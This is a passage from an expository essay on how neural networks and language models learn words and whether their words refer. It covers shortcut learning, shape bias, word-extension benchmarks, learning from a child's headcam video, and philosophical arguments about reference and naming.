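A caption is a looser kind of pointing than a label. If a caption reads "our cat on her favourite blanket", both "cat" and "blanket" are paired with the whole picture, and the model can learn which word refers to which object only from other pictures. The infants in Smith and Yu's study faced the same task with "bosa" and "manu". Training treats the other captions in the batch as mismatches for the picture, which is sometimes wrong because one of them may describe another cat.

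The model may also learn which level of classification a word belongs to from how people describe pictures. Someone who photographs a Siamese usually writes "cat" rather than "mammal". In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) found that two models that take both pictures and text prefer names at this middle level of generality, as people do, and suggest that the models acquire the preference from the human data in their training.

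### Wolves in the snow

A network can fit every training example and still learn the wrong rule. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. The best-known example is a classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but responded to snow. Demichelis attributes the error to the training photographs, in which the wolves were all in snow, and finds it unsurprising that "wolf" should designate snow for a machine in the linguist's position.

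Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people could detect the fault. They chose 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features that an existing network extracted from these photographs. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

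The experiment therefore shows how a shortcut can arise, but not how often one arises by accident. The rules "wolf" and "snow" give the same answers on all 20 photographs, so the loss is the same for both. Even a thousand more photographs of wolves in snow would not have changed this, but a few of huskies in snow would have, because the two rules label them differently.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe an unplanned shortcut. A classifier was trained on an old collection of internet discussions to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing, but only 57 per cent of pages from other websites. It had relied on details such as authors' names, which helped only within the collection, so testing it on messages from the same source hid the fault. When the researchers removed many of these details, accuracy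 fell to 89 per cent on the old messages but rose to 69 per cent on the new pages.

These errors are less radical than Quine's problem, since a single photograph of a wolf on grass separates "wolf" from "snow". Demichelis also concludes, following Wittgenstein, that it "seems doomed to failure" to ask why a system calls one object a cat and another a dog, because applying a word is a matter of use and not of rules. The wolf experiment is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cause. After seeing which parts of each picture had most influenced the answer, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Demichelis accepts that partial interpretations are useful, but here a partial one was enough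 to find the rule behind the errors.

### Texture and shape

Even a large and varied set of photographs can fit more than one rule for applying a word. Ordinary photographs of cats show both the shape of a cat and the texture of its fur, so a network can learn to rely on either. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied mainly on texture, while people relied on shape. Given a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, a typical network classified it as an elephant. When the researchers trained networks on pictures whose textures did not match the objects, the networks relied more on shape.

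The preference for texture is no longer typical of the best image models. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested whether five vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, use shape when they extend a new word. They generated pictures of 90 things, including ordinary objects, hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and objects unlike anything that exists. They gave each an invented name, such as "blomwich" for a chair. They then altered the pictures in up to 20 steps, for example by changing the colour, texture or background, bending the shape, or removing parts.

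The models received an original picture and an altered one and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the new name. Thirty people answered the same question about 800 pairs. The two sets of ratings mostly matched on which changes mattered. Adding or removing parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings most, while changes of colour and background had little effect. But the models applied the words too widely. After about ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

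Part of this may come from a tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues gave one of the models, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of completely different objects, and it still answered 6 for 30 per cent of them. They assumed, but did not test, that any person would have answered 1 or 2. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show how widely the strongest models of late 2026 extend a new word.

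### New words from a few examples

In another test, Tür and colleagues asked the models to name the altered picture. The models used the invented word most for wholly novel objects and least for ordinary ones, which they often still called by their usual names. This resembles children's reluctance to accept a second label for an object.

Children also use that reluctance to find the right object, as with the spoon and the garlic press. Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, tested whether models do this. They made pictures of rooms containing familiar toys and an invented object, and asked "Where is the dax?" They counted only cases in which the model had recognised the familiar toys, and scored each model by

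(*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B*)

where *A* is how often it picked the invented object and *B* how often it picked a familiar one. With one familiar toy in the room, six models scored between −0.11 and 0.47. With two, all the scores fell, by 0.46 on average, and only one stayed above zero.

Thai and colleagues conclude that the models have only a weak tendency to give new names to new things. But much of the fall in scores comes from the scoring method, because a model that picked an object at random would score 0 with one familiar toy and −0.33 with two. Two of the six models scored above chance in the harder rooms and four scored below it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no location for the new object nearly 90 per cent of the time, which may reflect caution about an unknown word more than a failure to reason. All the models improved when the question listed the objects in the room, as in "a dog,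 a cat, and a dax". The list supplied the names of the familiar objects, which a child has to remember.

Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, studied a much simpler learner to test how well similarity alone supports word learning. The learner used a network trained on unlabelled pictures to turn images into vectors. For each invented word, it averaged the vectors of five pictures, and it gave a new picture the word with the closest average. With three words to choose from, it was right 94 per cent of the time when each word stood for one category, such as cats. When a word covered two categories, accuracy fell from 85 per cent for the most similar pairs to 53 per cent for the least similar.

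Five examples were enough because the network already grouped pictures in a useful way before it was trained on any of the words. Its earlier training played the role of the inborn sense of similarity that Quine attributed to human learners. Like Quine's learner, it had trouble learning a word for both frogs and trucks, although such a word is no harder to define than one for both cats and dogs.

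Similarity did not fully explain how people use a new word. Vera reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data on how adults extend a word like "fep". Adults applied the word to 1 per cent of the animals that were not dogs when the examples were three Dalmatians, and to 78 per cent when the examples were three different animals. (These figures again average over animals, vegetables and vehicles.) Yet by the network's measure, the animals that were not dogs were on average almost as far from the three different animals as from the three Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum's size principle does predict the difference in the adults' answers.

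Vera also tried learners that accept any picture within a fixed distance of the examples. The best learner's acceptance rate rose by 67 percentage points between the two conditions, compared with 76 for the adults. This 9-point gap is small, so similarity may account for more of the effect than the average distances suggest.

### One child's recordings

Most image-text models learn from far more material than any child gets. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with text from the internet. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked what a similar but much smaller model could learn from one child's experience. The child had worn a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of this video, about 1 per cent of the child's waking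 time, with 37,500 transcribed utterances. They paired each utterance with images from the same moment and trained the model by the method used for captions.

The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures, one of which showed what the word named. For 22 words, such as "ball", "crib" and "stairs", it chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. CLIP scored 66.7 per cent on the same pictures. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the images, the model's score fell to 26.7 per cent. It had therefore learned from the way words and scenes occurred together. It also needed a good way of comparing pictures, since it scored 38.0 per cent with an image network whose weights stayed random.

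The test pictures came from the child's own recordings, so the model may have been recognising particular objects, such as the family's crib. The small model had learned to extend some words to new objects, but with limited success. On 64 words tested with unfamiliar objects against a white background, it scored 34.7 per cent, compared with 99.4 per cent for CLIP, and it got more than half the answers right for only 16 of the words.

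One of the model's errors closely matches the gavagai story. The adults mostly said "hand" when the child was playing with sand, and the model came to associate "hand" with sand. Nobody selected the recordings to produce this error.

Vong and colleagues also compared ordinary talk with deliberate labelling by giving the image network pictures that people had labelled with single words. A version trained on 1 per cent of these labels did slightly better than the model that had learned from utterances. By a cautious estimate, one labelled picture was as useful for training as at least seven natural utterances. Pointing at a thing and naming it saves a learner effort, even if the learner could learn the word without it.

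The researchers conclude that a program can make real progress on word learning without built-in rules such as mutual exclusivity or a preference for shape. The evidence supports this for a small set of common nouns. But both the recordings and the test made the task easier. The child turned towards what interested them, and the adults often talked about it, so the child's attention had already narrowed what the camera recorded. The test offered only four pictures, far fewer candidates than a real room contains.

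Vong and Lake repeated the work in 2025 with all three children in the same collection of recordings, using software to transcribe about 500 hours of video. They trained a separate model for each child and tested 41 words in pictures from that child's own surroundings. The best models scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent, where chance was again 25 per cent. In the recordings of the child whose model scored lowest, the parents often talked to each other about things out of view. Giving the first child's model about 3.5 times as much material as in 2024 raised its score on the original 22 words only to 63.2 per cent.

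### Showing the pictures before the words

In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Lisa Bylinina (2026) tried the opposite order, supplying pictures first and then only text. The paper describes the experiment as a test of the account of word learning in Augustine's *Confessions*. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by a vector. These vectors normally start out random, and the model adjusts them as it learns to predict missing words in text. Bylinina gave some of them a different starting point.

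The pictures came from four collections in which people had marked and named a total of 563,000 image regions. For the word "banana", for example, Bylinina took every region with that name, turned each into a vector with an image network that had never processed any text, and used the average as the word's starting vector. Words that named no region started with random vectors. The model then trained on about 10 million words of text, repeated ten times, and received no more pictures. Because people had already marked and named the regions, the model, unlike Augustine's child, did not have to work out which part of a scene a word went with.

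Bylinina combined three image networks with three vocabulary sizes and compared each of the nine resulting models with one that had the same vocabulary but random starting vectors. On a test of whether models know the properties of objects, the pictures raised scores in all nine comparisons, by 1.30 percentage points on average. The benefit disappeared when the questions included distracting material. On a standard grammar test, the differences went in both directions and averaged close to zero. Scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks for which models receive extra training, also rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.08 points on average, but Bylinina did not investigate why.

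Bylinina then built a test of visual properties with 7,416 items. In each, the model has to give a higher probability to a sentence like "A cucumber is green" than to "A dune is green". In three repetitions with one of the image networks, the model that started from pictures scored 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9 points higher than the other model. Neither model did well. In one repetition, the one that started from pictures got between 58 and 65 per cent right, depending on the property, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

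If pointing explains the gain, it should be largest for the words that had pictures, but this test cannot show whether those words are the ones that improved. Pairs in which both nouns had started from pictures gained about 3 points, compared with about 1 point for other pairs. However, words with pictures also tend to be common words. Among the most frequent nouns, 726 pairs had pictures for both and only 3 did not. When Bylinina compared pairs of similar frequency, the gains were almost equal, at 1.2 and 1.0 points. In addition, 76 per cent of the nouns classed as having no pictures contained a piece, shared with other words, that had started from pictures.

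In a follow-up experiment to test whether pictures caused the gain, Bylinina added pictures for 1,155 words that had none, most of them uncommon. One program wrote scene descriptions containing these words, a second turned the descriptions into images, and a third located the objects in the images. If pictures caused the gain, results should have improved for these words and stayed the same for the others. Results for these words did not improve reliably, and the overall score on the visual test changed by 0.5, 0.0 and −1.0 points in three repetitions.

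This result is weak evidence against pointing, because the new starting vectors were nearly all alike. Their average similarity was 0.71, compared with 0.002 for those from real photographs, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The generated images shared a style, and the averages captured that style more than the objects.

The pictures nevertheless had a lasting effect on the original models. By the end of training, the vectors' similarity to their starting points was only about 0.15, but words that had started close together still tended to be closer than they would otherwise have been. For the nouns in the visual test, the correlation between the starting and final arrangements was 0.31, compared with 0.10 in the model without pictures. Correcting for what all the vectors had in common reduced these figures to 0.09 and 0.02, so the effect on nouns was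 small.

The effect was stronger for words such as "the", "every" and "three", which also occur in the names of regions. Although nobody can point at "every", the model that started from pictures predicted such words slightly better in new text, giving the right one a probability about 8 per cent higher on average. It showed no benefit on any test of grammar or meaning. The averaged pictures may contain something about what these words mean, or they may only provide a more useful starting arrangement than random numbers. Researchers could test this by starting each word from another word's pictures, much as Vong and colleagues shuffled the child's utterances. If the gain survived, it would not depend on matching each word with the right pictures.

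## Judging whether a machine's words refer to things

A program can sort photographs of cats perfectly without using "cat" as a word for cats. It would sort them just as well if its designers changed the label to "class 3". A language model that has processed only text has never received a picture of a cat, but when it outputs "cats have retractable claws", most readers take the sentence to be about cats, and to be true. If they are right, a machine's words can refer to things without the machine pointing at them.

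Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, explain why it matters whether a model's words refer to things. Suppose a model writes in a biography of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano that "Peano taught in Bologna". He taught in Turin, but if the model's word "Peano" refers to nobody, the sentence isn't false. Most of the debate is about whether the words refer, and leaves open whether the machine itself refers to anything by using them.

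### Ants and a text message

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine that ants leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that a student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which made the same mistake, so his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. When Luke uses the name "Peano", it still refers to Peano because he borrowed it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

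Sceptics argue that a language model receives only strings of symbols, and that the shape of a string does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in the training text, unlike the ants' trail, have a history of people using them to refer to things. This history can fix what a word refers to even if the model has no access to it, just as Luke can refer to Peano without access to the history of the name.

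If they are right, the same word could refer to different things in two identical models. A model trained on texts from Putnam's Twin Earth might have the same weights as one trained on ours, but its word "water" would refer to XYZ.

Baggio and Murphy object to Mandelkern and Linzen by imagining a model trained on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think that even if this model became as fluent and accurate as one trained on Wikipedia, we would obviously learn nothing about reference from it. But Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that the model's words refer to nothing, because the trails have no history of people using them to refer.

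Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name traces back to him. They do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer. If members of the community must also be able to draw ordinary inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, language models should have little trouble, since they are good at learning connections between words. Kripke's requirement that a person who picks up a name *intend* to use it with the same reference is harder to meet.

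### Borrowing a word without intending to

When Luke says "Peano", he intends to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but this intention doesn't make the name refer to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore consider a weaker requirement, that a speaker intend the word to refer to whatever it refers to in the community. This intention can be implicit, as it presumably is in a small child. They leave open whether a language model can have it.

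Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a language model's words can refer without any intention on the model's part. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states. Like Raatikainen, he thinks that speakers who have already learned a name need no further intention, as long as they do not decide to use it differently. A machine that cannot form intentions trivially meets this condition.

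Koch accepts that when a speaker first picks up a name, something must make his use continuous with other people's. An intention does this in human beings, and training does it in a language model by making the model use words as they occur in its training texts. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases like that of a man who names his aardvark "Napoleon", and Koch thinks that the design of language models excludes such cases too. He extends the argument to words such as "gold" and "tiger", because people pass these on in the same way as names.

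Training alone ensures only that a word appears alongside the right other words, and "water" appears alongside the same words on Twin Earth as it does here. Koch therefore also needs the history of the training text to connect the word with its referent. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that chains of human communication extend to a model's uses of names, but holds that its outputs can still be meaningful and true. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and prefers an account inspired by J. L. Austin, a British philosopher who studied what people do by speaking. Koch has since defended his use of Kripke against Green.

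Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, had already applied the causal theory to a different type of system. In their example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. She cannot find the answer in the calculation, because it consists of millions of operations on numbers. But the programmers had trained the network on millions of old cases until its numbers came close to the scores human assessors had given. With other training data, the same program might have estimated people's political affiliation instead.

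Cappelen and Dever think that existing causal theories depend too much on accidental features of human beings, so they propose looking for a more general pattern that includes human naming as one instance. Koch generalizes Evans's theory that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. He suggests that for a language model, the information could be data about which words occur near the name. The main source of that data would still be the name's bearer, by way of the people who wrote the texts. The method needs some limit, however, because if the pattern is general enough, almost anything with a history will count as having a baptism.

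### A desire to refer

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argued that causal links to a thing are not enough to make a word refer to it. Uses of the word "gold" have causal links to gold, but also to jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and undetected fake gold. According to Müller, one of these links is the relevant one only because a speaker wants to refer to that metal with that word. He raises the same difficulty about pointing at a cat.

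Müller describes a computer as changing one symbol into another by a purely mechanical process, much as a vending machine takes coins and releases a can without understanding any rule. He argues that to give its symbols meaning, the computer would have to want them to stand for things, but a system whose symbols are still meaningless has no wants. He concludes that a mind that was just a computer could have meaningful symbols only if they were built in from the start.

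Müller compares such a system with the man in John Searle's "Chinese room", who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions in English. Searle argued that the man would never learn Chinese this way. Müller replies that the man is much better off than a computer, because he understands the instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it.

The argument is stronger against a machine's first naming of a thing than against reference borrowing. If people have already made "gold" a word for the metal, a language model does not have to pick out the metal again from among all the causes of the word. The argument also assumes that no computational process could amount to a desire. Müller suggests that computers lack desire, but anyone who thinks the mind is a computer will reject this.

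### Sensing and acting

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how symbols can mean something to a system that connects them only with other symbols. The problem resembles Locke's regress of definitions. Harnad answered that the system must be able to recognise and deal with the things its basic symbols stand for, by sensing and acting. In 2024, he still held that ChatGPT does not understand, because its words lack this direct connection with the world.

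Devitt also uses the term "grounding", but he means an act that one speaker can perform for others. Harnad requires every system to have its own connection with things. The system can then use that connection to learn further words from descriptions.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that learns English by listening in on people who live on land. It may learn to produce the word "coconut" exactly as they do, but it has never been on land and cannot connect the word with coconuts. Koch considers this a poor test of reference. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms.

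A defender of Harnad could reply that Putnam could at least recognise trees, so he already had words he had grounded for himself when he borrowed "elm". Mandelkern and Linzen describe a man, Izzy, who has no such words. He has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where he reads and sends messages on a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy refers to Peano.

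This may show that reference does not require sensory contact with things, but it leaves open whether reference requires intentions, because Izzy plainly wants to get out. Harnad's demand is also more plausible as a condition for understanding a word than for the word having a referent.

### Whether any words refer

Baggio and Murphy object more generally that people, not words, refer to things. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what happens in people's minds rather than by links between words and things. In their view, "lion" by itself refers to nothing, though someone can use "that lion" to refer to an animal.

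They add that causal histories suit only names and words for natural kinds. The histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts, not to things that someone could have pointed at. "Here" refers to the speaker's location, and it is unclear where a language model is. They also point out that models process pieces of words, such as "motion" and "lessness" for "motionlessness", and that these pieces need not have histories of their own. This last objection seems weak, since a typewriter prints one letter at a time and its words can still have histories.

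Baggio and Murphy still want to allow that a machine's statements can be false. They suggest that a summary of physics papers can be *about* electrons even though neither the machine nor its words refer to them. On their account, the text is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. But then human usage determines what the text is about, which is close to Mandelkern and Linzen's view. And if Baggio and Murphy are right that words never refer, machines are not a special case, because Kripke's baptiser did not give "gold" a referent either.

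### Copies and new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the view that language models are tools for passing on what people have written. If a page about Shakespeare falls out of a book into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to copy the page. They call this "derivative" reference because it depends on the reference of the original.

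Language models, however, mostly produce sentences that nobody has written before. A program that copies single words at random might by luck print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think that each word would have its usual meaning, but that the sentence as a whole would have none, because only chance connects the words. If a program instead replaces the name in an existing sentence and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

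They argue that language models preserve the *intelligibility* of their training text in a similar way. Models produce intelligible sentences because people wrote intelligible ones, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. New sentences can therefore be meaningful even if the machine intends nothing.

As Lederman and Mahowald report, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that this is not enough. They argued in 2023 that a model's words refer only if some standard connects their use with the world, so that a use can be correct or incorrect. In their view, current models get such a standard mainly when people rate their answers and engineers use the ratings to adjust the models. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, objects that this later training hardly changes how a model represents language, and that earlier models without it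 had similar abilities. This does not quite refute Coelho Mollo and Millière, because two models with the same abilities could still differ in whether their words have a standard to meet.

### Saying "rats" and meaning cats

A person who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". What he said is false, because "rats" referred to rats even though he did not intend to say it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, use such slips to argue that words do not need intentions to have their ordinary meanings.

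Stone and Stojnić agree with the sceptics that chatbots probably have no intention to communicate, since engineers train them to produce text that suits the conversation, not to convey any particular statement. But Stone and Stojnić reject the view, which they attribute to Kripke and the American philosopher David Kaplan, that a speaker's intention determines which word he has used. They argue that it depends on which entry in his mental dictionary produced the sound, and on the history that connects that entry to the word's coining.

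English has two words spelled "racket", for example. One means a piece of sports equipment and goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the other means noise and imitates a sound. A language model learns to represent "racket" with different vectors depending on whether words like "tennis" or words like "din" occur nearby. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the model has acquired both words and can choose between them.

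The slip shows that a speaker need not intend each word he uses. It is weaker evidence about a machine with no intentions at all, because the man who says "rats" learned the word as an ordinary speaker with many intentions. Stone and Stojnić compare the machine to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though it does not intend to follow the rules. This comparison suits established words, whose rules people have already settled.

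### Marion Starlight

A newly invented name has no earlier uses from which to inherit its reference. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state facts about them. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was connected with the committee that oversaw the Terror and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before.

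They also propose a harder test, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so that even the things named are new. They expected models to succeed but did not test this systematically.

If the new names refer, their reference might still come from somebody's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers, its creators, the user who wrote the request and the reader. They object that a model would behave much the same without the ratings, that its creators might have built it for another purpose, and that a random process could have generated the request. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but a reader can also find meaning in marks that the wind leaves in sand.

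The simplest explanation may be that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks this theory might be true should treat a model's use of new names as evidence that language models have intentions. On other theories, such as those that require consciousness, the same behaviour may be much weaker evidence.

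Stone and Stojnić reply that the name "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre whatever its inventor intends. Suppose a friend plays the same game and writes much the same text, but means to describe the politician Paul Barras and gets the facts wrong. Stone and Stojnić think the text is still about Robespierre, but other readers may well say that the friend has made false statements about Barras. The description does not fit Robespierre perfectly, because GPT-4 credited Marion Starlight with a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate. The best-known pamphlet of that kind was by Emmanuel Sieyès, who, unlike Robespierre, survived the Revolution. So Stone and Stojnić need to explain how closely a description must fit a person for the name to refer to that person.

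### Naming an animal seen through a camera

Suppose a research ship lowers a camera into a deep trench and sends the pictures to a model that processes images and text. The camera shows a transparent animal with spines, unlike anything in the model's training data. A biologist types "Make up a name for this kind of animal", and the model outputs "This is a glimmet". If she starts to use the word, she has performed the baptism herself, because the model only supplied a string of letters that she could have picked at random.

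To find out whether the *machine* can perform a baptism, we have to leave her out. Suppose the ship's computer sends the request automatically whenever an animal matches nothing in its catalogue. Nobody reads the answers, but the model receives a log of its earlier answers with each new picture, and it labels three more of the animals "glimmet". None of these philosophers discusses this case, but their theories suggest answers.

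| View | Has the machine named a kind? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Müller | No | The machine has no desire for the word to stand for anything. |
| Harnad | Only if it can also recognise and deal with glimmets | The camera provides sensing, but a basic word also needs a connection with action. |
| Baggio and Murphy | No | Only people refer to things. |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Undecided | The new word has no earlier history that could give it a referent. |
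| Koch | Yes, by description | The word can stand for whatever kind of animal is in the picture. |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes, if interpretationism is true and an intention best explains what it does | A system with intentions can name things as people do. |
| Mollo and Millière | Only if some uses of "glimmet" would be incorrect | Reference requires a standard that connects use with the world. |
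| Stone and Stojnić | Yes | The animal prompted the sentence, and the conventions of English make the sentence introduce a name for it. |

Koch says that language models cannot name things by pointing, because they have no direct contact with the world. This reason does not apply to a model with a camera. But his argument that training can replace an intention covers only words that a model picks up from other people. He would need a further argument to show that a machine can name something new by pointing.

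Those who answer yes still face the qua problem. The words "kind of animal" in the request work like Putnam's marker and exclude the water and the spines, but they don't settle whether "glimmet" names a species or a larger group. The log may help, since it records which animals the model later called "glimmet".

An experimenter could also tell the model that a fifth animal looks like a glimmet but has a completely different anatomy and ancestry. If the model withdraws the name, it treats the first animal's kind as the standard, as Kripke's baptiser does with gold. If it keeps the name, "glimmet" may only describe a certain look. An interpretationist could count withdrawing the name as evidence of an intention. Müller would presumably regard it as another mechanical response.

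The disagreement would matter in practice if the biologist found the log a year later and began to use the word. On Stone and Stojnić's view, she would be borrowing a name that already refers to a kind, so she could apply it to the wrong animal. On Müller's view, the log contains no name to borrow, so she would be introducing the word herself, and the first animal she called a glimmet would be a glimmet.
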